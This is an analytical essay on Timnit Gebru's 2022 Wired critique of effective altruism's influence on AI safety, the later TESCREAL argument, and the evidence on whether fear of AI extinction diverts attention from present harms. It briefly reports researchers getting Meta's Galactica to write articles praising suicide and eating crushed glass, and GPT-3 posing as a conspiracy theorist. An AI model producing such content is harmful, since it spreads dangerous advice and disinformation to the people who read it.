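# Timnit Gebru's 2022 Wired essay on effective altruism and AI safety

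## The essay of November 2022: its background, argument and first replies

*Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* is an opinion essay by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, published in the technology magazine Wired on 30 November 2022. Gebru argued that effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with several billionaires among its donors, was steering artificial intelligence research and had created a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety. Two of her claims are still disputed. The diversion claim is that concern about AI causing human extinction takes attention, money or regulation away from the damage that existing systems do. The race claim is that people and money devoted to AI safety helped start and speed up the competition to build more powerful AI.

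### Background

Gebru was born in Ethiopia to an Eritrean family and became known for research on bias in facial recognition software. From 2018 she worked at Google, where she co-led the ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In 2020 she and Mitchell wrote a paper with the linguist Emily M. Bender and others about large language models, systems trained on vast amounts of text to predict likely sequences of words. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) warned about the energy and money that such models consume, training data too large for anyone to document, and fluent output that repeats prejudices found on the web. The paper uses "stochastic parrot" to mean a program that strings words together by probability, without reference to their meaning.

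Google's managers told the authors to withdraw the paper or remove the employees' names from it. Gebru asked who had reviewed it and how, and wrote that if Google would not meet her conditions, she would discuss a date for leaving. On 2 December 2020 the company ended her employment at once. Google says it accepted her resignation, while Gebru says it fired her. She told MIT Technology Review twelve days later that she had learned of it from her own staff. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, defended the decision on the paper, which he argued ignored recent work on reducing bias and energy use. A year later Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute. She received a Right Livelihood Award in September 2026 for "challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence", according to ABC News' *Right Livelihood Award honors women taking on autocrats, discrimination and unchecked AI*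 (2026).

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, then directs money and people to them. Many people knew it for its work on global poverty. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, a history hostile to the movement, recounts that in 2016 EA's main funder, Open Philanthropy, made AI safety a priority, and EA's careers service, 80,000 Hours, ranked existential risk from AI as the world's most pressing problem. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

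Longtermism partly explains that ranking. *Response to recent criticisms of longtermism*, a defence posted on the movement's online forum, defines it as the belief that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, because future people matter and there could be very many of them. Kessler, a critic writing in the International Journal of Communication, traces longtermism to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and his Future of Humanity Institute, to EA and to Silicon Valley.

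These longtermists most fear a catastrophe caused by artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system able to do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people, though definitions vary. AI safety here means the research and policy field concerned mainly with preventing catastrophe from advanced AI. AI ethics, Gebru's field, is concerned mainly with the harms of systems already in use, such as bias, surveillance and exploited labour.

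In mid-November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX declared bankruptcy. Its chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of EA's largest donors. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, a critical essay in the journal Radical Philosophy, reports that the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of EA, advised Bankman-Fried in 2012 to "earn to give", or take a well-paid job in order to donate the money. MacAskill later advised FTX's charity, the Future Fund, which committed $14 million to his own main organisation, the Centre for Effective Altruism. The bankruptcy gave journalists who had paid little attention to EA a reason to look at it.

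About a year before the Wired essay, Gebru posted a Twitter thread against longtermism and the AI safety field, quoting an essay by the philosopher Émile P. Torres. She and Torres later coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of ideologies that they see behind the pursuit of AGI.

### The argument, step by step

The essay opens with the FTX scandal. Gebru writes that the press was scrutinizing EA because of Bankman-Fried but had paid less attention to the movement's role in setting the AI research agenda. She then argues that a belief leads, through a series of steps, to people being harmed, and she gives examples of each step.

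1. Effective altruists put an AGI apocalypse at the top of the world's problems. Gebru's example is the careers advice of 80,000 Hours, whose two most recommended paths were technical research on AI safety and work on the governance of AI. Effective altruists think that AGI is probably inevitable, she writes, so they aim to make it beneficial, which she compares to creating "a benevolent god rather than a devil".

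2. The movement's billionaires pay for work on "beneficial" AGI. She names Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Bankman-Fried, Dustin Moskovitz of Facebook, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, and two cryptocurrency entrepreneurs, Vitalik Buterin and Ben Delo. For Thiel and Musk, whose membership is the least obvious, she offers some evidence of a connection: they spoke at EA conferences in 2013 and 2015 respectively, and Musk called longtermism a close match for his philosophy.

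3. That money helped create the companies that are trying to build AGI. Musk and Thiel were among the founders who committed $1 billion to OpenAI in 2015, with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Former OpenAI executives founded Anthropic, which describes itself as an AI safety and research company. By Gebru's account it had raised $704 million the year before, most of it from Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried.

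4. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in 2020, set off a race to build larger and larger models. The race then spread to programs that generate images from text, such as OpenAI's DALL-E and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion. Gebru's example of its effect on caution concerns faces. OpenAI had restricted the sharing of photorealistic generated faces on social media, newer companies such as Stability AI called measures of that kind "paternalistic", and OpenAI dropped the restriction.

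5. The race yields hateful text, disinformation and stereotyped images. Here the example was days old. Meta had released Galactica, a language model meant to summarize papers and write scientific articles, and took down the public demonstration after three days, because researchers had got it to produce articles on the benefits of suicide and of eating crushed glass. Of the image models she writes that they can produce child pornography and reinforce stereotypes.

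6. "Research priorities follow the funding." Effective altruists found and finance institutes, companies, think tanks and university groups devoted to the kind of safety that OpenAI made popular. Gebru therefore finds it unsurprising that the field promises a magnificent future while it turns out products that harm marginalized groups in the present.

7. Campus programmes and prizes recruit the next researchers. EA pays "community building grants" for recruitment at major universities, and its chapters teach classes on AI safety at Stanford and elsewhere. An upcoming safety workshop at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, advertised the Future Fund as its sponsor and offered $100,000 in best paper awards, a sum Gebru had not seen in any academic discipline. The Future Fund's team had resigned two weeks before.

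Gebru closes with an alternative, Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation in New Zealand that built language technology to revive the Māori language. It also wrote a data licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, which requires that data taken from Māori people benefit them first. She contrasts this with Stability AI, which scraped artists' work without consent or credit while promising "AI for the people".

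The example fits what she, Bender and their colleagues had recommended the year before. They advised developers to gather only as much data as they could afford to document, and praised Masakhane, a project in which researchers develop machine translation for African languages using participatory methods and without terabytes of text. The essay's alternative is therefore a different way of building language technology, with a named community in charge of its own data. The essay contains no proposal for what governments or companies should do about AGI.

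### What Gebru argues for and what she asserts

The best-supported part of the essay's argument is its account of harms, because the *Stochastic Parrots* paper had already made that case at length. *Stochastic Parrots* tabulated the growth of language models from BERT in 2019, with 340 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), to Switch-C in 2021, with about 1.6 trillion. It argued that size does not make data representative, because internet access is uneven, web crawls and filters narrow the sample further, and the views of people with power are over-represented. A model that learns from such text can reproduce its slurs and stereotypes, and the output can then enter the training data of the next model.

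"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also cited concrete cases. Two researchers on extremism, McGuffie and Newhouse, had shown that GPT-3 could write in the persona of a conspiracy theorist, which would give recruiters an easy way to fill a message board with apparent sympathizers. Israeli police had arrested a Palestinian man after machine translation turned his "good morning" on Facebook into "attack them". When Gebru wrote in 2022 that the dangers she had warned of continued to unfold, she pointed to Galactica as a new example of what the paper had predicted. These examples don't measure how common the harms are or how they compare with the benefits of the same systems, but an opinion piece of this length could hardly have done so.

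The links between the money and the harms are much weaker. Gebru lists the billionaires and then writes that "as a result" their money has shaped the field in ways that hurt marginalized people. Her argument depends heavily on that causal claim. Galactica came from Meta and Stable Diffusion from Stability AI, and she ties neither company to EA funding. She connects them to EA only by claiming that GPT-3 set off the race, which she supports with a sequence of events but no evidence about why Meta or Google built their systems. (Bender and colleagues had dated the growth in model size from 2018, two years before GPT-3.) A reader can accept every example of harm and still doubt that effective altruists are to blame.

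Gebru also uses "beneficial AGI" ambiguously, applying it both to companies that train large models and to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small nonprofit known for research on how to keep an AGI from causing catastrophe. A donor might want to fund one kind of work without wanting the other done. Her conflation is partly excusable, since OpenAI made it too. In the mission statement she quotes, the company commits to building safe AGI directly, but says it would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others do so.

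Gebru gives no argument about existential risk itself. She calls the apocalypse "hypothetical" and says that "the privileged few" imagined it, and in her first sentence she describes EA as an overwhelmingly white and male group. She does not dispute that AGI is possible, that people might lose control of it, or any other premise of the case for existential risk. Bender and colleagues had argued in 2021 that language models learn only the form of language and understand nothing. If true, this would be a reason to doubt that larger language models lead to AGI, but the essay does not make that argument.

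Gebru's complaint about EA is that a few rich people are choosing which dangers a whole field will study, and it would have some force even if the danger they chose were real. Her remark about privilege fails as a rebuttal, because who holds a belief is poor evidence of whether it is true, but she probably did not mean it as one. The complaint applies her earlier views to a new set of funders. In the interview with MIT Technology Review two years earlier, she had rejected the ideal of a scientific "view from nowhere" and argued that the people most affected by a technology should have a very big say in it from the beginning. She had also called for more independent research, so that scientists would have a choice beyond corporations and the US defence research agency DARPA, and she wanted conferences to reconsider how much company money they take.

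Gebru's claim that effective altruists helped to start a race towards AGI could hold even if the risk of extinction is real. If AGI is as dangerous as they believe, helping to start that race would be a graver fault by their own standards than by hers. Her other main claim, that they divert money and attention from present harms to a future catastrophe, is more open to challenge. Whether that is a mistake depends a good deal on how likely the catastrophe is, which Gebru does not address.

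### First replies

In an early response from inside the movement, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum reposted the Wired essay in full, treated it as misinformation, and asked whether to set up a database of misinformation about EA in large news outlets. The post did not identify any false statements in the essay. It received three comments and ended up with a score of minus five. Readers were voting on the essay, the misinformation label and the proposed database all at once, so the score is weak evidence of what they thought of Gebru.

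Two comments were about the database. One commenter thought it was a bad idea because rebutting such articles would waste valuable time and a campaign against critics would repel the careful people EA hopes to attract. The commenter dismissed such articles as "bad-faith hit-pieces" and did not address any of Gebru's points. The person who replied conceded some of this but argued that journalists target the movement because nothing stops them.

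The third commenter had read the *Stochastic Parrots* paper and thought it made a good case about harm to marginalized communities. The commenter thought Gebru's error was to believe that investors with narrow financial aims had captured EA, and that the best way to prove her wrong would be to work on the problems she raised. The commenter listed several, including the carbon footprint of AI, propaganda, the exploitation of workers who produce datasets, technological unemployment and the concentration of power in organisations that deploy AGI. The commenter also would not miss large language models if companies withdrew them from public use and kept them for research.

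This was a generous answer, but it addressed a slightly different charge from the one in the essay. Gebru had described money flowing "in support of an ideology with billionaire adherents". In her account, the donors direct their money according to their belief in the ideology, so showing that EA is free of their commercial interests would not refute that account.

Effective altruists had answered her earlier Twitter thread with more substance. One argued that the present harms of technology were a weaker cause than global poverty, factory farming or existential risk, judging by the scale of each problem, how neglected it was and how readily money could reduce it. Another objected that critics were attacking a caricature, and that the case for AI safety was strong even for someone who cared only about people alive today. This second objection applies better to the thread than to the essay,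 where Gebru mentions longtermism only once, as "a more extreme offshoot of EA" that Musk found close to his own philosophy, and attributes the concern with AGI to effective altruists in general. Others in the movement wanted an alliance, including one forum user who called Google's dismissal of Gebru and Mitchell unfair and suggested that researchers on bias and on extinction had enough in common to work together.

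Outside EA, the essay drew more notice than debate. The Social Science Research Council, an American nonprofit, posted the opening of Gebru's essay among its field notes on 13 December 2022, without comment. Sean Illing interviewed her for *Is ethical AI possible?*, an episode of the podcast The Gray Area. The episode lists the essay as a reference, next to an article on the exploited labour behind AI that she wrote with Adrienne Williams and Milagros Miceli in October 2022.

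Direct replies in the first weeks were few and short. OpenAI released ChatGPT on the day the essay appeared. Fuller answers to Gebru's claims came in the following years, mostly from people responding to other work by her or her allies, or to the public warnings about extinction that began in 2023.

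## From the essay to the TESCREAL critique, 2023 to 2026

In the Wired essay, Gebru blamed the pursuit of AGI mainly on effective altruism and its donors. Within a few months she was tracing it to seven ideologies, whose initials she and Torres combined into the name TESCREAL. Torres had belonged to the longtermist community for years before turning against it.

The two explained the acronym at a live event in July 2023, and Truthdig published the transcript as *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* They had set out to write a paper on eugenics, the project of improving the human population by influencing which traits people pass on, and its place in the AGI movement. But every person they named needed a list of affiliations. Their main example was Nick Bostrom, a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement in the 1990s, had close ties to the rationalists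 and effective altruists, and helped to found longtermism. Repeating such lists made it "impossible to get to the point", Gebru recalled, so they shortened the lists to initials.

*TESCREAL*, a page on the website of Gebru's institute, DAIR, dates the term to 2023, when it appeared in a draft of "The TESCREAL bundle: Eugenics and the promise of utopia through artificial general intelligence". Newspapers and magazines were using the term by May. The journal First Monday published the finished paper on 14 April 2024, after a year of public argument, so some of the objections are to Torres's articles and not to the paper.

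### The seven ideologies

Torres went through the seven at the July event, and Globaia has published a guide to the paper's account of them for general readers. In brief:

- **Transhumanism** is the view that people should use technology to enhance their bodies and minds until they become "posthuman".
- **Extropianism**, the first organized transhumanist movement, dates from 1988 and combined hopes for limitless growth in intelligence and lifespan with faith in free markets.
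- **Singularitarianism** is the expectation that AI will improve itself until it far surpasses human intelligence, in a sudden break with earlier history.
- **Cosmism**, in the modern form that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel set out in 2010, looks forward to posthuman beings who spread through space and re-engineer the universe.
- **Rationalism** here means the community around the website LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 to improve human reasoning. Many of its members came to see AI as the most important problem.
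- **Effective altruism** is the movement that the Wired essay was about.
- **Longtermism**, in the strong version that Torres usually attacks, is the view that the value of what people do now depends almost entirely on its far-future effects.

### The argument of the 2024 paper

In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres asked which ideologies drive the attempt to build AGI. They drew on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting about money and institutions, and histories of eugenics. Anuja Jaiswal (2025) goes through their findings part by part in a summary of the same title for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

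The paper's history begins with two waves of eugenics. First-wave eugenicists, from Francis Galton in the nineteenth century onwards, wanted people with "desirable" traits to have more children and others to have fewer or none. The second wave followed advances in genetic engineering, which made it conceivable to alter people within a single generation. Transhumanism connects the two waves. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. According to Gebru and Torres, the other six ideologies all have close ties to transhumanism and so share its origins in eugenics.

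They also share people, funders and offices. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for Effective Altruism had offices in the same building for years. The paper's list of wealthy supporters includes most of the names in the Wired essay and adds Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Marc Andreessen. Including Andreessen changes the target, because he wants AI developed as fast as possible and is dismissive of the safety field. The paper groups people who fear AGI with people who want to hurry it.

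Gebru and Torres group the TESCREAL ideologies together because they see in them a shared picture of the future. At the July event, Torres divided the bundle's adherents into "doomers" and "accelerationists", who both imagine digital minds, immortality and space colonization. In Torres's account, the two groups differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone before that future arrives. Gebru and Torres call the utopia and the apocalypse "two sides of the same coin" and compare the outlook to a religion.

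Next they argue that the prejudices of the first wave have survived. Globaia lists several of their examples. In 1996 leading Extropians ranked races by intelligence on the movement's mailing list. Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks included "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children. The Centre for Effective Altruism tested a score for people's expected long-term value, and the former effective altruist Carla Cremer reported that it subtracted points for an IQ of 100.

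Finally, Gebru and Torres argue that the language of safety helps companies avoid responsibility. A company that presents AGI as a safety problem can call itself an AI safety organisation while it releases unsafe products and gathers power.

The Wired essay had already made this last charge and covered the donors, the harm to marginalized groups and the image of AGI as a god. The TESCREAL critique adds five of the seven ideologies, the word "eugenics" and the history behind it. It also adds the engineering argument that nobody can test the safety of a system that has no defined task, which is a reason to think AGI would be unsafe whoever built it.

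### One movement or seven?

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, Ozy Brennan concedes that the label has a use. Yudkowsky wants AI research paused indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI are responsible for deaths. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique and that intelligences descended from ours should spread across the stars. Brennan compares this to Republicans and Democrats both taking liberal democracy for granted, and thinks such assumptions need to be pointed out to outsiders.

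Brennan objects that Torres treats the assumptions behind a debate as the beliefs of everyone who takes part in it. An effective altruist can accept the arguments for worrying about advanced AI and reject transhumanism, and Brennan says this is not uncommon. In an FAQ published at about the same time, Torres denied ever having claimed that everyone who identifies with one of the seven ideologies is a "TESCREAList". Torres would not count effective altruists who work only on global poverty or animal welfare and have no interest in AGI or longtermism.

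Torres's exemption covers the easy case but leaves unclear the status of the person in Brennan's example, who does care about AGI but rejects the posthuman future. This matters because much of the AI safety field may consist of such people. *TESCREAL*, a later reference entry by Torres, describes a "movement" that dates back to the early 1990s. Calling it a movement claims more than calling it a "bundle", since people usually know which movements they belong to.

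Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind LessWrong, made this point as a joke on a podcast in December 2024: "I've never in my life met a cosmist", he said, though apparently he was great friends with them. Cosmism is the weakest member of the set, and Gebru and Torres could drop it without losing much of their case. It enters the argument mainly through Goertzel, who popularized the term AGI and co-edited the first book on it. Gebru said in July 2023 that she had not known what cosmism was until she read that book. Brennan treats it as a near-synonym for extropianism.

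In June 2023 Eli Sennesh and the sociologist James Hughes went further, in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank that favours left-wing futurism. They called TESCREAL a conspiracy theory that ties together mutually exclusive doctrines. The conspiracy charge is the weaker objection, because Gebru and Torres describe no secret plan. Their evidence consists largely of published writings, shared offices and reported donations, and for a few central figures such as Bostrom the overlap is plain. The charge of incompatibility is stronger. A libertarian who trusts markets to steer technology and an effective altruist who wants governments to restrain it cannot both be right, so anyone who attributes AGI to both has to explain which of their beliefs led to it. Gebru and Torres point to a shared utopia, but Brennan says the label misdescribes people who reject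 that utopia and still worry about AI.

The philosopher Seth Lazar told Religion News Service in May 2026 that the TESCREAL account "is highly polemical" and leaves out parts of AI's history that do not fit. Torres replied that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", which addressed the tone but not the history, the more serious criticism. Gebru had partly conceded the point about history three years earlier, at the Truthdig event. She said that the pioneers of deep learning, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had worked for decades outside the bundle, and that their field merged with it through companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI. By that account, the seven ideologies gave some founders a goal, but the methods came from researchers outside the bundle.

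Brennan also accuses Torres of misreading thought experiments. Torres often cites Yudkowsky's question of whether it is worse for one person to be tortured for fifty years or for an unimaginably large number of people each to get a speck in the eye. Yudkowsky chose the torture as the lesser evil. Torres takes this as a sign of what such people might do for the sake of utopia, and cites the violence of earlier utopian movements. Brennan replies that moral philosophers routinely discuss repugnant cases to find out where principles and intuitions conflict, and that nobody has been able to put Yudkowsky's choice into practice.

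This is a fair defence of the puzzle, but Brennan concedes that ethics professors mostly ignore their own conclusions outside the classroom, whereas rationalists and effective altruists act on some of theirs, "and there, of course, comes the danger". They avoid the worst conclusions by stopping at some point, which they call "getting off the crazy train", and Brennan admits that they struggle to give a principle for where to stop. So Torres has found a weakness in the reasoning. To show that it makes the movement dangerous, Torres would need cases in which people acted on the extreme conclusions, and Brennan is right that Torres offers few.

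### What a eugenic ancestry can show

Torres considers it uncontroversial that transhumanism is a form of eugenics, the "liberal" kind that leaves the choice to individuals. This is true almost by definition if eugenics means any deliberate attempt to improve human traits, but the word then no longer implies the coercion and racism that made the first wave infamous. Torres thinks a liberal programme would end up restricting freedom in practice, a prediction about policy that would need its own argument.

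The origins of an idea are poor evidence of what the people who use it now believe. Galton, who founded eugenics, also developed the statistical ideas of correlation and regression, and researchers who measure racial bias in algorithms use both without sharing his views. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the same method to the critics, tracing their talk of millenarian beliefs to Christian theological debates of the early and middle twentieth century. If a view's origins discredited it, that history would count against Gebru and Torres too.

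The paper's more direct evidence therefore matters most. The mailing list, the IQ score and the approving citations of Charles Murray, a writer notorious for his claims about race and intelligence, show that some leading people held or tolerated ugly views, regardless of what Huxley thought in 1957. But Gebru and Torres claim that such attitudes are "pervasive". A handful of quotations can't establish that, particularly when some are almost thirty years old and Bostrom thought the dysgenic risk relatively unimportant. It would take a survey of the communities and a comparison with people of similar background.

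The link between the attitudes and the technology is also weak. DAIR states on *The TESCREAL Bundle*, its page about the paper, that these prejudices result in systems that harm marginalized groups. But Gebru had already given a simpler explanation in *Stochastic Parrots*, which is that the prejudice is in the training text. A company of committed anti-racists would face the same problem if it trained a model on the same text. Ideology might explain why a company released the model anyway, but the wish to make money would also explain it.

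*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) suggests a way to keep the criticism without faulting ideas for their origins. It separates the general concept of AI safety from particular conceptions of it, and places the ideas that Gebru and Torres attack within one conception, which takes a definite view of AGI's place in human history. Someone can reject that conception and still want AI to be safe. Other scholars have built on Gebru and Torres's genealogy. *Whose Safety?* (2026) uses it to argue that the "humanity" these utopias promise to liberate does not include Black and marginalized people. The question of who benefits from these plans would be worth asking even if eugenics had never existed.

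### Testing a system with no defined task

Jaiswal reports the engineering argument against "unscoped" systems, whose makers have not said what they are for. To test a product, an engineer has to know its purpose, who will use it and under what conditions, and what would count as failure. The makers of an AGI promise that it will do anything, so an engineer has no list of uses to check. Gebru and Torres conclude that nobody can design tests to establish what such a system should and should not do, so trying to build one is inherently unsafe. Size adds to the problem, as *Stochastic Parrots* had warned, because so much training data goes undocumented. Gebru and Torres recommend building "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead.

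None of these steps involves Huxley or the Extropians, so a reader can reject the whole history and still accept the argument about testing. The history is meant to explain why anyone would want a machine that does everything. Other researchers have reached similar conclusions without the history. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal* (2025) argues that researchers should stop pursuing AGI because the pursuit makes it harder for them to set productive goals.

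In a 2024 article in Science, Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and others called on governments to prepare for AI systems that cannot be safely tested. Their worry differs from Gebru's, because a system might be dangerous to test even if everyone agreed on its purpose. But Gebru and Bengio were both warning about the limits of testing, though she had described him the year before as having gone into "full-blown Doomer mode". An effective altruist who recommended a recording of one of Gebru's talks expected others in the movement to agree with much of the last part, where she argued that AGI is inherently unsafe.

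Gebru and Torres state the argument too strongly. A hospital could test how well a general language model summarizes its discharge notes, and a laboratory could test whether the same model helps people make weapons. Each result would be evidence about that particular use. But no finite set of tests can cover every use the public will find, and a company that advertises a model for everything is asking customers to trust it well beyond what anyone has checked.

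Systems built for a narrow, defined task can also do harm. At the July 2023 event Gebru mentioned people falsely accused of crimes because face recognition had misidentified them, and students falsely accused of cheating because teachers had relied on programs that claim to detect AI-written text. Still, anyone can measure how often a detector is wrong by testing it on essays of known authorship, and OpenAI eventually withdrew its own detector. A general model has no single error rate to measure. The narrower conclusion, that developers should offer a system only for the uses they have tested, still holds despite these objections, and it would restrict most of the general chatbots now on sale.

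## Does fear of extinction divert attention from present harms? Evidence from 2023 to 2026

The claim that fear of extinction diverts attention from present harms is separate from Gebru's argument about testing, which would hold whatever people feared most from AI. The diversion claim spread widely in 2023, after a run of public warnings. An open letter in March called for a pause in training the most advanced models, and in May Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about the dangers. On 30 May researchers and company heads, including Sam Altman, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Nature argued in a June editorial that such talk got in the way of regulating the harms AI was already causing. In October Joy Buolamwini, who had worked with Gebru on facial recognition, said that it diverted both resources and legislators'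 attention.

The claim can mean at least three things. The first is that people worry less about bias or job losses once they hear about extinction, which an experiment can test. The second is that money and researchers go to a remote danger instead of present ones, which should show up in grants and publications. The third is that governments regulate for the wrong danger, which should show up in laws and official summits. Evidence on one version does not settle the others, because voters might stay worried about bias even if every new grant went to preventing extinction. Gebru's essay was about money and research, but the best evidence so far is about public opinion.

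### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the most direct test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity, another read about its immediate harms, and a third read about its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

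Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The extinction headlines strengthened the belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If they also diverted concern from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines on those ratings, in points.

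| Rating of immediate harms | First or second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they occur (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests some results will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, only the rise of 0.18 was clearly still significant. The fall of 0.42, the only result that fits the diversion claim, narrowly missed the usual threshold. It did not recur in the third study, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement, not just one per category as in the second. The fall was therefore probably due to chance, unless Britons, who made up half of the second sample and none of the third, react differently.

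The paper's title makes a stronger claim than its findings support. The two researchers report finding no "consistent evidence" of systematic distraction. Hoes was also careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present ones. Five headlines are much less exposure than years of news coverage, and participants could rate every problem as serious without having to choose which one should get the next law or grant.

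Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who is himself worried about extinction, called the result "rather definitive" and thought people should have expected it. He sees the two worries as complements, since someone who learns of a new reason to fear a technology does not usually become less afraid of it in other respects. He grants that a fixed budget forces a choice, and that some remedies for today's systems would not work on more powerful ones, but he thinks most measures against one danger are harmless or helpful against the other. The Zurich data fit his psychological claim reasonably well, but he also read the charts as showing that extinction headlines clearly increase concern about immediate harms, which only the first study supports. Surveys of newspaper readers cannot confirm his claims about measures and budgets.

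Some evidence also comes from outside the survey. In late 2023 a user of the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that people on both sides were asserting the diversion claim or its opposite without checking, and set out to check. The user worked in AI governance and disclosed being closer to the side that worries about extinction. One of the five strands of evidence was Google searches since January 2022. The user assumed that general interest in AI drives searches both for existential risk and for topics such as algorithmic bias, then estimated what further effect searches for existential risk had on searches for those topics.

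For most topics, the author could not distinguish the effect from zero. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for Emily Bender rose by 0.4 and those for the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, rose by 0.3. Searches for copyright fell by 0.3, and the author named this topic as the possible exception, but the estimate for "AI ethics" was also negative, at −0.1, with a margin of error that just excluded zero. Total searches for AI ethics still rose by a full standard deviation after the warnings of spring 2023, and advocates such as Bender and Meredith Whittaker gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before.

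ChatGPT had made nearly everything about AI more popular by then, so these figures rule out a collapse of interest in present harms, but that interest may still have grown more slowly than it otherwise would have. The statistical model was supposed to address this problem, but it works only if nothing else affected both kinds of search at once, which the author admitted was unlikely.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 respondents. Existential risk was the weakest theme for mobilizing people in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and to children were the strongest. A theme that moves people so little is unlikely to crowd out their other worries. But a campaign group that spends its advertising budget on extinction has less left for messages that mobilize people more, so in that limited sense there is a trade-off.

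### Money and research effort

The forum author also looked at grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two large funders of AI ethics. In 2021 Ford gave Gebru's institute, DAIR, $1 million over three years, and in August 2023 it gave another $1.1 million over two years. Ford's support for the Algorithmic Justice League rose from $570,000 over five years to $1.33 million over three. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without giving a deadline.

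These are a few grants from a few donors, and some may have been decided before the warnings, since foundations can take many months to decide. The author claimed only that the worst and most immediate outcomes now looked implausible, which seems right.

The figures don't really test the essay, though. Gebru argued that donors from effective altruism were deciding what AI researchers work on, not that the Ford Foundation would abandon her field. Her argument could be true even if DAIR's own income doubled. The safety money may also have taken nothing from AI ethics, because a donor who had never heard of AI extinction might have paid for malaria nets instead. Establishing diversion would require knowing what the donors would otherwise have funded and what the researchers would otherwise have studied. Diversion is more plausible for researchers than for money, because there are only so many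 able graduate students in machine learning, and the campus programmes and prizes that Gebru described exist to influence what they choose to study.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) is the closest thing to a count of researchers. Roytburg and Miller cite the Wired essay as a source of what they call the distraction argument, but decline to judge that argument. From 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, they used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 on safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both.

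This even split makes it unlikely that safety had drawn nearly all researchers away from ethics. It is weak evidence against a milder diversion, because nobody knows how many ethics papers there would have been otherwise. The sample leaves out preprints and company reports and includes two specialist conferences on AI ethics, so it may undercount safety work. But the safety category includes ordinary research on robustness as well as work on loss of control, so many of its authors may have no interest in extinction.

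Roytburg and Miller mainly studied who writes with whom. 83.1% of collaborations were between authors from the same camp. Five or fewer co-authorship links connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when they randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels. They describe the links between the camps as fragile because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest routes from one camp to the other. But the figure is 52.9% with shuffled labels, so that concentration has little to do with safety and ethics in particular. Among authors with at least two papers in the sample, 51% had matched keywords from both fields, which suggests the camps are less separate than the 83.1% figure implies.

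Two groups can ignore each other while both grow, so their separation is not evidence that one diverts attention from the other. The separation is a problem for Mowshowitz, though, because if work on one danger often helps with the other, researchers who seldom write together are probably missing some of the benefit. Roytburg and Miller give an example: people who audit systems for bias could use the methods that safety researchers have developed for examining the inside of a model.

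### Regulation

In October 2023, five months after the statement on extinction, President Biden issued an executive order on AI. It dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses alongside the dangers of advanced models. Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". The forum author took it as the best evidence that policy had not been diverted, and added that members of Congress had introduced bills that year on privacy, workers' rights, deepfakes and election interference. But introducing a bill takes little effort, and the range of topics in the order does not show which of them officials later enforced.

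The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 is evidence that fear of extinction does divert attention from present harms. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extinction, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together. The organisers had said beforehand that existing national and international processes were best placed to deal with bias, misinformation and automation. That division of labour is reasonable if those processes are effective, though critics could fairly reply that heads of government do not attend most of them.

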